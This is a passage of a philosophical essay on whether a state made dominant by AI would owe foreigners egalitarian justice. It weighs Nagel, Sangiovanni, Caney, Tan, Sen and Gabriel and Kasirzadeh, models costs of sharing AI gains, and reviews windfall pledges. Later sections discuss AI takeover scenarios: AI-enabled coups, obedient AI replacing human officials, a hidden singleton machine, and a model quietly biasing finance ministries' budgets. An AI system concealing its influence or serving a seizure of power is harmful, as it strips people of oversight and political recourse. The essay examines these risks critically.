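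The fourth step is the weakest. The surgeon pays more tax than the cleaner, so she could say that her fair return should be larger. Sangiovanni can reply that the surgeon can pay more only because of the same shared institutions. That shows she cannot claim all 190 units as her own work, but many unequal divisions would still give the cleaner something back.

Duties based on reciprocity extend to some noncitizens, such as a foreign engineer in San Francisco or an undocumented immigrant who works and obeys the law, because they help sustain American institutions. Sangiovanni also accepts that cooperation between countries creates duties of its own. He thinks these duties are weaker than equality because international bodies depend on states to tax and police people. His view therefore allows for duties between Nagel's two options, full equality and humanitarian help.

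### Foreign labour and minerals

Sahebi and Formosa describe how AI developers rely on low- and middle-income countries for much of the mineral supply for their hardware and much of the labour for labelling data and screening disturbing material. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda mine more than half of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. In 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had taken home less than 2 dollars an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT.

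The problem is older than AI. Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate by Jason Hickel and colleagues that rich countries drained $242 trillion worth of resources and labour from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015, about thirty times what those countries received in aid. Hickel and colleagues valued poor countries' labour and materials at rich countries' prices, so their figure measures how much prices favour rich countries. Anyone who thinks the lower prices were fair will reject the word "drained".

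On Sangiovanni's theory, these workers do not gain a claim to equality by cooperating with Americans. The Kenyan labeller helped to make a product, but her taxes pay for the police in Nairobi, not in San Francisco. OpenAI and its contractor may owe her better pay and care for the psychological harm, and Sangiovanni could insist on both without saying that she should be as well off as an American.

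A defender of the reciprocity theory would have more difficulty with what a Kenyan worker's government contributes. An American company can hire in Nairobi because Kenyan schools teach English and Kenyan courts enforce contracts, and Kenyans pay for both. Kenyans therefore supply Americans with some of the goods that the theory treats as special. The defender could answer that Americans get only a tiny part of their security and prosperity from Kenyan institutions, which is true today. It would be less true of a state that ruled the world directly and whose wealth depended on the taxes and obedience of people everywhere. Reciprocity would then support equality across the whole population.

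Sahebi and Formosa use the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI makes it harder for people in poorer countries to reach the threshold of capabilities that a life of dignity requires. A miner whose lungs fail, for example, has fallen below it. Like humanitarian duties, the duty to help people reach this threshold ends once they reach it, so the argument supports a claim to better treatment rather than to equal shares.

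### If automation ends the need for foreign workers

AI may also end the cooperation. Developers already use models to grade other models' answers, which people used to do. Suppose that 5 of each Malawian's 13 units come from labelling data for the AI state, and that its models then learn to label data themselves. Each Malawian falls to 8 units, 2 below the minimum, and has a humanitarian claim to those 2 units. Malawians also lose any continuing claim that depended on their work, so on this theory the AI state owes them less for cooperation than before, even though it has grown richer.

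The labellers could argue that they helped build the system that replaced them. That is a good reason to pay them for past work, perhaps with a royalty for as long as the models use their labels, and it does not depend on any claim based on the shared knowledge that went into the models. But these payments would not help a farmer who never labelled anything, and the most money would go to the countries that had been most useful to the AI industry, which may not be the poorest.

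Automation threatens citizens of the AI state as well. If machines produce nearly everything, and a tax on their owners pays for the government, most citizens will contribute neither work nor money. Sangiovanni can say that they still contribute by obeying the law, since the owners of the machines are rich only because millions of people leave their property alone.

Some foreigners contribute in that way too. Malawians who do not copy the AI state's software, and Malawian judges who punish those who do, help keep the software's owners rich. Sangiovanni would probably think this contribution too small to create a duty of equality, and for most Malawians it is. But an unemployed citizen of the AI state might contribute little more. And if software made theft and copying impossible, neither the Malawians nor the unemployed citizen would contribute anything by refraining from them.

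Few people would accept that the unemployed citizen had then lost her claim to a fair share. A defender of reciprocity would have to base the citizen's claim on another ground, such as her equal worth as a person, as with citizens too disabled to work. A Malawian whom the AI state no longer needs could appeal to the same ground.

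## Sharing the gains from AI: claims that do not depend on who rules

Some cosmopolitans think a person can have a claim to a fair share of the gains from AI without working for the AI state or living under it. If an unemployed citizen of that state has such a claim simply because she is a person, it is hard to see why someone in Malawi would not have the same claim.

### Two worlds that never met

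The philosopher Simon Caney defends this view with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A prosperous society and an extremely poor one know about each other but have no contact. A woman in the rich society and a woman in the poor one have the same abilities and needs, and they work equally hard. The first woman has far more, and Caney can find nothing that entitles her to it. She was lucky in where she lived, and he thinks the inequality is unfair even though no institution connects the two women.

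Charles Beitz, one of the first philosophers to apply Rawls's principles to the whole world, took longer to reach a similar position. Rawls had asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class or talents. In 1979, Beitz argued that they should not know their nationality either, because world trade had made everyone part of one scheme of cooperation. Under this argument, a country that traded with nobody would have no claim. In a 1983 article, he argued instead that people count equally in the choice of principles because each of them can form a plan of life and act from a sense of justice, whether or not they take part in trade.

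Kok-Chor Tan keeps a role for institutions. In *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* (2006), he argues that a person's birthplace is a natural fact, neither just nor unjust, but becomes a matter of justice when global institutions turn it into a disadvantage. AI fits this description well. If a model trained in California mainly enriches Californians, that is the result of property law, tax law and borders, not nature. Tan's argument does not require a shared ruler, but it would not cover Caney's two societies.

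Critics of Caney imagine the island of Atlantis rising from the sea into a perfectly just world. Each Atlantean has a few diamonds, which make her richer than the average person elsewhere. If Caney is right, the Atlanteans have to share them, and a just world has become unjust merely because people found out that somebody else was better off. The critics think equality matters only within relationships, where it stops some people from dominating others.

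Reglitz (2011), in *Global Egalitarianism as a Practice-Independent Ideal*, also thinks that equality matters between people who share no institutions. But he objects only to inequalities that do not benefit the worst off and that people can remove without waste, so the Atlanteans would not have to throw their diamonds back into the sea.

Both examples are persuasive partly because of their details. Caney's poor society is extremely poor, so a humanitarian duty could explain why the gap bothers us. Diamonds are a luxury, so it is easy to feel that nobody needs a share. Suppose instead that everyone outside Atlantis has 13 units, safely above the minimum of 10, and that each Atlantean has 1,000, thanks to a machine that could serve the whole world with few more resources than it uses to serve the island. Keeping the machine at home now looks wrong to many people, although nobody is in need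 and no outsider has met an Atlantean. But the Atlanteans would also lose very little by sharing it, so people may be objecting to meanness rather than inequality.

### When luck becomes injustice

Nagel thinks people can complain of injustice over an arbitrary difference only when an institution that demands their support turns it into an advantage for others. Caney's two women share no such institution. As with the two pupils whose essays went to different teachers, nobody has treated one of them worse than the other. On Nagel's view, the poorer woman therefore has a claim to help only if she is in need.

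Tan replies that Nagel treats inequality as the default and a shared government as the exception. Even if a government's demands are enough to create duties of equality, something else might also create them. Tan thinks equality is just as plausible a starting point. If two strangers from different countries wash up on a beach and find a crate of food, few people would let the first to reach it keep nine tenths just because the two share no government. This is persuasive for goods that nobody made, but people made AI, so those who want to share its gains have to say what its makers are entitled to keep.

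Tan also asks why only the supposed authors of a law may demand a justification for it. He imagines a village that stretches a net across a river to catch more fish. Enough fish get through for a second village downstream to survive, but its people may have to work longer hours for the same catch. On Nagel's account they have no standing to complain, because their basic rights are intact and nobody put up the net in their name. Tan thinks the people upstream owe them an explanation for making them worse off.

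He is surely right about the net, but it does not establish a claim to equality. Tan concedes that people have little ground for complaint if another country's laws treat them less favourably than its own citizens but leave them no worse off than they would otherwise be. Suppose the AI state's automated farms undercut Malawi's groundnut exports, and the farmer's income falls from 13 units to 11. The comparison with the net supports her complaint about the 2 units she lost, but not an objection to the AI state's citizens having 1,000. For that she needs Caney's premise that unchosen disadvantage is unfair in itself, which Nagel's supporters can reject without contradicting themselves.

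### Sen on justice without a sovereign

Nagel takes the link between justice and sovereignty from Hobbes. If Hobbes is right, Nagel writes, "the idea of global justice without a world government is a chimera". The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks this misreads Hobbes. In *Ethics and the Foundation of Global Justice* (2017), he argues that Hobbes was giving people reasons to have a state, not defining the limits of justice. People need some idea of justice before they can see how a state would serve it. The American revolutionaries of 1776 appealed to rights they thought people already had, years before they wrote their constitution.

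Sen also denies that we need a picture of a perfectly just world, with all its institutions in place, before we can call anything unjust. Opponents of slavery could see that abolishing it would make the world much less unjust, though they disagreed about the ideal society and could go on disagreeing about other questions, such as how much of the economy the government should run. People can make such comparisons across borders, as they did in arguing about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the same way, someone could judge that a world in which each Malawian gets 40 units is less unjust than one in which each gets 13, without first designing a world government.

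Sen removes an obstacle to global equality but does not prove that anyone owes it. Nagel could join the cross-border discussion that Sen wants and still rank worlds only by how many people fall below the minimum, because the comparative method does not require him to count inequality above it. Sen closes with Hume's remark that the boundaries of justice grow as societies deal with one another, in proportion to "the force of their mutual connexions". This remark fits a theory on which duties increase with contact better than it fits Caney's case of two isolated societies.

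### Five arguments for sharing technology

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI. They set aside whether everyone should also have a say in how it is governed. They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers copy it without paying. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then offer five arguments for sharing the benefits, which differ in whom they cover and how much they support.

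| Argument | Who can appeal to it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People whose basic needs go unmet | A minimum |
| Beneficence | Anyone whom the technology could help greatly at modest cost to its owners | A share of no fixed size |
| Circumstances of birth | Anyone with worse prospects because of where she was born | Something close to equal life chances |
| The tree of knowledge | Anyone who helped to produce or sustain the knowledge behind the technology | A return on the contribution |
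| Global economic institutions | Anyone living under the rules of the world economy | Anything from a minimum to the difference principle |

The argument from human rights has support in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The claim ends once people's needs are met, but the level of those needs can rise, because what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of the time. If AI made good medical care cheap, the minimum might rise from 10 units to 15, and a Malawian with 13 would then have a claim to 2 more. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that most uses of AI are not yet needed to secure people's basic rights.

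Beneficence has no such ceiling. In its mildest form, it requires people to do something extraordinarily good when it takes little sacrifice. Building advanced AI costs a great deal, so its owners may say that sharing the gains is not a small sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should measure the sacrifice against the good it would do, which could be vast. Richard Miller, who derives America's duties from its use of power, disagrees and thinks the absolute size of the sacrifice matters. Either way, beneficence does not depend on the gap between rich and poor. It supports giving the farmer more because she would benefit, and it would support the same gift if the givers were only slightly richer than she was.

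The argument from birth comes closest to requiring equality. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is about fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country, and she did nothing to deserve it. The argument applies to every unchosen difference in prospects, however well off the worst-off person is. It also avoids disputes about history, because the cause of the gap does not matter. But it is Caney's argument applied to technology, so anyone who agrees with Nagel about luck will reject it. It also allows some inequality, since people who freely put effort into an invention may deserve a reward.

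The argument from the tree of knowledge starts from what AI companies took from others to build their systems: the logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, publicly funded science, and a great mass of text. Nozick denied that merely receiving a benefit obliges people to give something in return. In his example, neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns to entertain the street for a day. He thought that someone who had enjoyed listening from their window could still refuse to give up a day when their turn came. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies do more than passively receive a benefit, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

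This is a good reply, but it is less clear that everyone is owed something. A fisherman on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI, not even work like that of miners and data labellers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that nobody could measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to spread the benefits to all. That justifies a simple payment scheme, but it doesn't show that the fisherman has a real claim. He would have a claim if humanity owned the earth's natural resources in common, as Thomas Paine believed, because the industry would then owe him rent for its copper and silicon. The rent might be small, since raw materials account for little of AI's value.

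The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, concludes directly from this common inheritance that everyone should have a permanent, unconditional income. But an heir is entitled to a share of an estate, and that share may be worth more or less than the heir needs to live on.

The remaining argument relies on the trade and finance rules discussed above in connection with the WTO. It applies only among people who share such rules, even if they have no common ruler. We share none with the Atlanteans, so the argument would give neither side a claim on the other.

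Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the five arguments all lead to the conclusion that everyone is owed something significant. The arguments agree most strongly about people in need. Once everyone is above the minimum, the argument from human rights no longer applies, and the case for sharing depends on premises that many philosophers reject. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also don't say how much counts as significant. They accept that the inventors of a technology may be owed more than others, and reject only the view that inventors may keep all the benefits. The AI state could accept their position and its citizens could still be many times richer than Malawians.

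### What each standard would cost

A made-up example shows how much depends on whether people have a claim to a minimum, a share or equality. It makes four assumptions:

1. The hegemon has 0.4 billion people and the rest of the world has 7.6 billion.
2. AI yields $20 trillion a year. All of it goes to the hegemon's citizens, in equal parts, unless they transfer some abroad. Other income does not count.
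3. People outside the hegemon are equally badly off and split any transfer equally, except that a minimum goes only to the poorest 0.8 billion.
4. Transfers reduce what there is to share, because owners invest less when they keep less. If the hegemon transfers a share *t* of the yield, the yield falls to 20(1 − *t*²) trillion dollars.

Suppose the minimum requires an extra dollar a day for each of the poorest 800 million people. That costs $292 billion a year, or about 1.5 percent of the yield. Under the fourth assumption, a transfer this small reduces the yield by only about $4 billion.

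The difference principle requires the largest possible income for the worst off. People outside the hegemon together receive *t* × 20(1 − *t*²), or 20(*t* − *t*³). This amount grows with *t* at first but shrinks once the loss of output outweighs the bigger share. It is largest when 1 − 3*t*² = 0, or *t* is about 0.58. The yield is then $13.3 trillion, of which $7.7 trillion goes abroad.

Strict equality requires the hegemon to transfer 95 percent, because 95 percent of people live outside it. The yield then collapses to $1.95 trillion.

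| Standard | Share transferred | Each citizen of the hegemon | Each person elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| A dollar a day for the poorest | 1.5% | about $49,260 | $365 for the poorest 0.8 billion, $0 for the rest |
| Difference principle | 58% | about $14,090 | about $1,013 |
| Strict equality | 95% | about $244 | about $244 |

The minimum costs each citizen of the hegemon about $740 out of $50,000, which is minor on almost any view. The difference principle costs her nearly $36,000. So Nagel and the cosmopolitans agree on paying the first 1.5 percent but disagree about most of what AI produces.

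Beneficence would probably require a transfer somewhere between the two. If the hegemon transferred half, its citizens would have $18,750 each and everyone else about $987. Raising the transfer to 58 percent would take about $4,660 more from each citizen and give each person elsewhere another $26. The difference principle requires this increase because only the position of the worst off counts under it. Someone guided by how much good a transfer does would hesitate, since the citizens would lose more than nine times as much in total as everyone else would gain.

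Everyone is poorer under strict equality than under the difference principle, and the poorest 0.8 billion get less than they would from the dollar a day. An egalitarian like Reglitz can therefore accept the gap between $14,090 and $1,013, because removing it would leave the worst off with less.

That result comes entirely from the fourth assumption. If transfers reduced the yield by half as much, to 20(1 − *t*²/2), the difference principle would give people outside the hegemon about $1,432 each and strict equality would give everyone about $1,372. If transfers did not reduce the yield at all, both standards would give everyone $2,500. So in this example, the choice between the difference principle and strict equality matters only when transfers reduce the yield.

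How much it would cost to share the gains from AI depends partly on what the owners choose to do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to Rawls that if talented people could work just as hard for less money, the inequality that motivates them is necessary only because they insist on it. His objection is stronger here, because an AI system does not work less when taxes go up. Only investment might fall, but a government that owned data centres could keep investing in them itself.

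*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (Nayebi 2026) models a less extreme case, in which the United States tries to fund payments worth 11 percent of its national income. If the government captures about 15 percent of the income from AI, AI must become 5 to 7 times as productive as it is today at the tasks it can automate. If the government captures a third, about 3.2 times is enough. Going from there to full nationalisation helps less. But the model assumes that people save and invest the same proportion of output however much the government takes, so we cannot use it to judge whether the fourth assumption is too pessimistic.

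The third assumption also simplifies a lot, because people outside the hegemon range from Swiss bankers to Malawian farmers. The difference principle would direct the money to the poorest first, so the farmers would get more than $1,013 each and the bankers probably nothing.

### Promises to share

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known plan for sharing AI's gains with the whole world. A company that signs the clause promises to give away a significant part of any extremely large profits it later makes from AI. The promise is easier to make early, while nobody knows which company will succeed.

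Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* makes a related proposal for a trust to manage the money, with assets belonging to all of humanity. Profits would count as a windfall at around 1 percent of world output, a threshold that is now more than $1 trillion a year. The trust would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and raise this floor as more money came in. The payments would start as a minimum, but the design sets no upper limit on them.

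Gabriel and Kasirzadeh still described the trust as a proposal in July 2026, and no major AI company appears to have signed the clause. The legal analysis *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies a risk that, even after signing, a company could pay out its profits to shareholders before they reached the threshold. It recommends writing duties of good faith and specific prohibitions into the contract.

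AI companies have made smaller promises. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged to give out $1 billion over the following year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Divided among the 0.8 billion poorest people in the example, that would be $1.25 each. In October Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Both companies were heading for stock market listings and presented sharing their wealth as a way to deal with the disruption of people's work (Pollard and Grantham-Philips 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). Five percent of one company's shares is far less than 5 percent of everything AI yields, which in the example would come to about $1 trillion a year, enough to pay for the dollar a day more than three times over.

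Some plans would share the gains from AI only within one country. Elon Musk has promised a share in his company SpaceX "to every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). A bill from U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders would tax the largest AI companies to create an American wealth fund. Nagel could defend limiting the gains to Americans, as long as they also met their humanitarian duties abroad. Caney could not, because a child is not responsible for being born in Lilongwe rather than Ohio.

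The Windfall Clause includes the child in Lilongwe, but it treats what she receives as a donation. If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that she already has a claim to some of the gains, a company that pays her is settling a debt and should not be free to decide whether to sign the clause.

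## A state that governs the whole world through AI

If one state governed both Lilongwe and Ohio, Nagel would have to agree with cosmopolitans that birthplace alone could not justify giving a child born in Lilongwe worse prospects than one born in Ohio.

### Singletons and runaway growth

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thinks one will more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. But he gives no date and counts peaceful federations as singletons, so we can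 infer little from his estimate about whether one state will come to rule the rest.

Bostrom imagines a singleton that is a machine, enforcing a few background conditions and almost undetectable in daily life. Suppose it only limits how much computing power each country can have, and this keeps Malawians at 13 units a year. The farmer has never heard of the machine, so it cannot have asked her to accept its authority. Julius's objection, that a tyrant could owe less by claiming less, applies even more strongly to a ruler who hides. The farmer has as much reason to object to the limit as a colonial subject had to object to a tax, but she doesn't know whom to complain to.

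A state might also reach this position without a war, by growing until the rest of the world hardly mattered economically. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this route. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones. The essay uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. Suppose the leader begins with 60 percent of world output and everyone else with 40, and k is 0.005, so that they start out growing at 30 and 20 percent a year:

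| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon afterwards, the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe growth before resources run short. It also applies only if the leader starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half.

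Copying is a bigger obstacle, because the leader has to invent each new technology while other countries can buy it and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would probably direct workers in German factories, for example, and the new robots would be in Germany. To outgrow the rest of the world, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if America and its allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, predicts that leaks will become rare once AI systems do the research, because no human will know the secrets. That may prevent spying, but customers could still copy a robot by taking it apart.

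Current American policy leads away from world government. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration is preparing for American dominance. But the administration hopes to achieve global dominance through technology exports, which also give other countries technology to copy. Exports on that scale would make the United States a dominant supplier without making it a world government.

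*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower to find out when a lead in AI lasts. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. In 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment could adjust, the leader was 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In about a fifth of runs, the follower tended to catch up.

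These percentages depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not odds, and Sytsma does not offer them as a forecast. In 96 percent of the runs that produced a 100-fold gap, the leader's technological advantage fed its own growth. Sytsma drew the number that controls this effect at random from between −0.3 and 0.5. The effect is present whenever the number is above zero, so about five in eight of all runs included it. A range with more negative numbers would have produced fewer runaway leaders.

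Other writers doubt that anyone can win such a lead. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in technology, and Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) denies that the two countries are in a race at all. Dan Wang, an analyst quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects AI to matter a great deal but thinks the outcome will also depend on electricity, manufacturing and how well companies use the technology. China is strong in electricity and manufacturing, and its best open models are only months behind. All this makes a state more likely to become a dominant supplier or a rule-setter over other states than a direct ruler of the world. Direct rule is still possible, particularly if AI research speeds up as much as Forethought imagines.

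### What six theories would require

The table shows whether each form of hegemon would owe foreigners egalitarian justice. The last row gives Caney's view that people have a claim to equality even if no institution connects them.

| Theory | Dominant supplier | Rule-setter over states | Direct ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | No | Disputed | Yes if it claims authority, otherwise disputed |
| Blake | No | Disputed | Yes |
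| Valentini | More than aid, but equality disputed | More than aid, but equality disputed | Probably yes |
| Cohen and Sabel | No, and inclusion disputed | No, but it owes inclusion | Yes |
| Sangiovanni | No, but it owes a fair return for work | No, but it owes a fair return for work | Yes if its subjects sustain it, otherwise disputed |
| Cosmopolitanism without institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

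All six theories support equality, or probably do, if the hegemon rules people directly, claims authority over them and depends on their taxes and obedience. So you don't have to be a cosmopolitan to think that such a state would owe the farmer what it owes its own citizens. If the hegemon merely supplies AI, only Caney's view clearly requires equality.

Under Nagel's and Blake's theories, whether an AI state that sets rules owes justice to Malawians depends on whether Malawi's government can refuse or soften its orders. If the government can do neither, both theories should treat the AI state as a direct ruler.

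Valentini's theory is harder to apply because she holds that justice across borders requires "more than statist assistance, but less than full-blown cosmopolitan equality". Tan (2014), in *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion*, accepts her account of coercion but doubts that it supports this limit. According to Valentini (2014), in *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate*, he grants that global and domestic principles may differ but thinks she has not argued enough for stopping short of equality. One argument for the limit is that the present rules of trade and finance leave most of what shapes people's lives to their own states. That argument would not apply to a state that ruled the world directly, because its subjects would have no other state. Such a state would therefore seem to owe everyone whatever Valentini thinks a government owes its citizens.

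Cohen and Sabel's requirement that rule-makers practice inclusion might also apply to a supplier, because its terms of service can work like rules. Suppose clinics in forty countries run on the supplier's software, which cannot register anyone without a digital identity card. Rural patients without cards then go untreated in all forty countries because of a clause that no parliament passed. The supplier should at least have to hear from those patients before it keeps the clause, even though it has not given orders to any government.

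On Sangiovanni's view, people ruled directly by the state would have a weaker claim to justice if it no longer needed their work and obedience. The same difficulty arose for the state's own citizens left unemployed by automation.

A world government would also turn national borders into internal ones. Once the AI state governs Malawi, keeping the farmer's nephew out is like forbidding the woman in the state's poor province to move to the capital. The state might still limit movement, perhaps because a city cannot house everyone who wants to come. But it would have to give the nephew a reason that took his interests as seriously as those of the city's residents.

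### Leaving foreign governments in place

Equality would be expensive, so a hegemon has a reason to govern without appearing to. Rich countries already want global governance without its obligations, and Nagel thinks a similar reluctance holds back the European Union. He suspects that the real obstacle to a European federation is that its government would face demands for justice that some of Europe's populations do not want to meet. The more common explanation is that Europe has too many languages and no common public life.

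Until now, thorough control of a foreign country has required officials, soldiers and courts there, so rich countries have had to choose between control and low costs. AI might let a hegemon have both. Malawi could keep its flag, its parliament and its seat at the United Nations while the hegemon ran the systems the country depends on. In the earlier example, this would save the hegemon 27 units a year for each Malawian.

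South Africa tried something similar under apartheid. In 1976 it declared Transkei, a poor region set aside for Xhosa-speaking black people, to be an independent country. Transkei had a parliament and an army, but South Africa funded most of its budget. The South African government took citizenship away from the black South Africans it assigned to Transkei, including many who had spent their lives in Johannesburg. It could then call them foreigners, with no claim to a vote or equal schools. The rest of the world refused to recognise Transkei, and hardly anyone now thinks its independence reduced what South Africa owed these people.

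Courts face the same problem with employers. Uber's contracts in Britain described its drivers as independent businesses, which would have left them without a minimum wage or paid holidays. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that they were workers. Uber set the fares and the terms, and it could penalise drivers who turned down too many trips, so the judges gave more weight to that control than to the wording of the contracts. Similarly, a hegemon that governs by software can call the Malawian government independent, but we should judge that claim by what happens when the government refuses its demands.

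Malawi governs itself if it can refuse the AI state's instructions without consequences its people couldn't bear, and if its own decisions then determine most of what shapes their prospects. By this test, the AI state can avoid owing Malawians justice only by giving up control. Nagel's comparison with marriage supports this, since a man can avoid a husband's duties by staying single, but not by marrying and keeping it secret.

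The control test also gives the hegemon a better incentive, because the easiest way to avoid owing Malawians justice would be to let Malawi run its own systems. Under a test of legal form, the hegemon could more easily keep a Malawian minister in office and tell him what to sign.

Formal independence still has value for the people who have it. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but the United States and many other countries never accepted the annexation as lawful. When Soviet power collapsed in 1991, the three countries could present themselves as old states regaining their independence. A Malawian government that has lost control of its banks might one day use its legal status in the same way. Malawians can therefore value that status without agreeing that it cancels what the hegemon owes them.

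A hegemon could also use a test based on control as a pretext. It might argue that because it already owes Malawians equality, it must be allowed to tax and administer them properly. But a state that owes people a duty because it controls them does not thereby gain a right to control them.

Control may sometimes be hard to detect. Suppose every finance ministry uses the AI state's model to draft its budget, and the drafts consistently favour low taxes on foreign companies. Nobody has ordered the ministers to accept them, but over the years most ministries have dismissed the economists who could have checked them. If the AI state chose the bias, it is making tax policy for a hundred countries. If nobody chose it, then on Miklosi's reconstruction of Nagel the lost revenue would be bad luck, because no one would be responsible. The AI state could not rely on that excuse for long, since it would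 become responsible once it knew about the bias and only it could correct it.

### Would justice follow power?

Nagel guesses that the path from anarchy to global justice must pass through injustice, but someone could reject this and still accept his view of who owes justice to whom. The guess depends on rulers having something to fear if they refuse demands for fairer treatment, as the British had in India. About a thousand officers of the Indian Civil Service could administer a country of some 300 million people only because Indians served as their clerks, policemen and soldiers. When Gandhi called on Indians in 1920 to leave government schools, courts and offices, he was trying to withdraw that help. The campaign did not end British rule, but the British could never be sure that the next one would fail.

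A government whose clerks and police were AI systems would not depend on human officials who could refuse its orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states have looked after their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, this reason could weaken even if nobody plans a dictatorship. A coup could have the same result much faster. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that people who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and those others could refuse. Forethought's work on outgrowing the world describes a small group that uses obedient AI systems to run both the government and the wider economy.

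Bostrom adds that a singleton could last forever if surveillance and other technologies let it stop every internal challenge. Foreigners might lose their influence even sooner than the hegemon's own citizens. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without frontier AI may have so little economic and political leverage that they can never again compete. A strike by Malawian clerks would have worried a colonial governor because he relied on their work, but a ruler who used AI for that work would not need to worry about one.

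Rulers sometimes make concessions for other reasons. Enslaved people in the British Caribbean had no votes, but a mass campaign in Britain helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833. A rebellion by tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans less than two years earlier also contributed, because it led many in Parliament to conclude that slavery had become too dangerous to keep. Parliament paid 20 million pounds in compensation, all of it to the owners. An AI hegemon might also have campaigners at home, and they could win concessions for the farmer. But AI police could prevent a similar rebellion, and after a coup there would be no parliament for the campaigners to persuade.

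An AI hegemon would also differ from Nagel's unjust institutions because it would face no rival states able to resist it. Nagel thought that conquest could no longer create sovereign power on a larger scale, so he expected strong global institutions to emerge from arrangements that the most powerful states could tolerate. Those states would still exist, and each could resist the others.

If AI removes people's power to resist, they need to settle the terms of the hegemon's rule before it is strong enough to ignore them. Other countries have leverage now because AI companies want their customers, factories and raw materials. Sytsma's model shows how quickly that leverage might disappear. He tested what happened if a follower country waited until the leading country was five times as rich before trying to slow it down. When the leader's technological advantage fed its own growth, even strong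 restrictions on hardware and technology prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 12 percent of cases. Earlier action worked better. The numbers depend on his assumptions, but a country plausibly bargains better before it becomes dependent. If so, letting unjust power arise in the hope of reforming it later would be a very bad gamble.

### The fear of despotism

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a state covering the whole world would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He expected a world government to be either a global tyranny or a fragile empire, with regions constantly fighting to break away. If they are right, a fair division of income would not make such a government acceptable.

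Size alone does not make a state despotic. India holds elections and has more people today than the whole world had when Kant was writing. In 1795 an order from London took months to reach Calcutta, and nobody in London could see whether officials obeyed it. AI systems could apply the same rule around the world within a second and report every exception. Regions that wanted to leave would then find it much harder to rebel, which makes Rawls's fragile empire less likely and his global tyranny more likely.

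A world state would also have no other states outside it. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when an ordinary state goes wrong: its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries show reformers what is possible. None of this could happen under a bad world state. Because nobody could leave a world state, Nagel's reasoning about involuntary membership implies that it should offer its members better terms than any existing country does.

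Good terms would have to include more than money. Suppose the AI state gives every person on earth the income that the difference principle requires, but allows no elections or opposition parties. It meets one part of what Nagel counts as justice but fails on democracy and political equality. The income is also insecure, because nobody can stop the ruler from returning the farmer to 13 units next year. She needs political power partly to protect her share.

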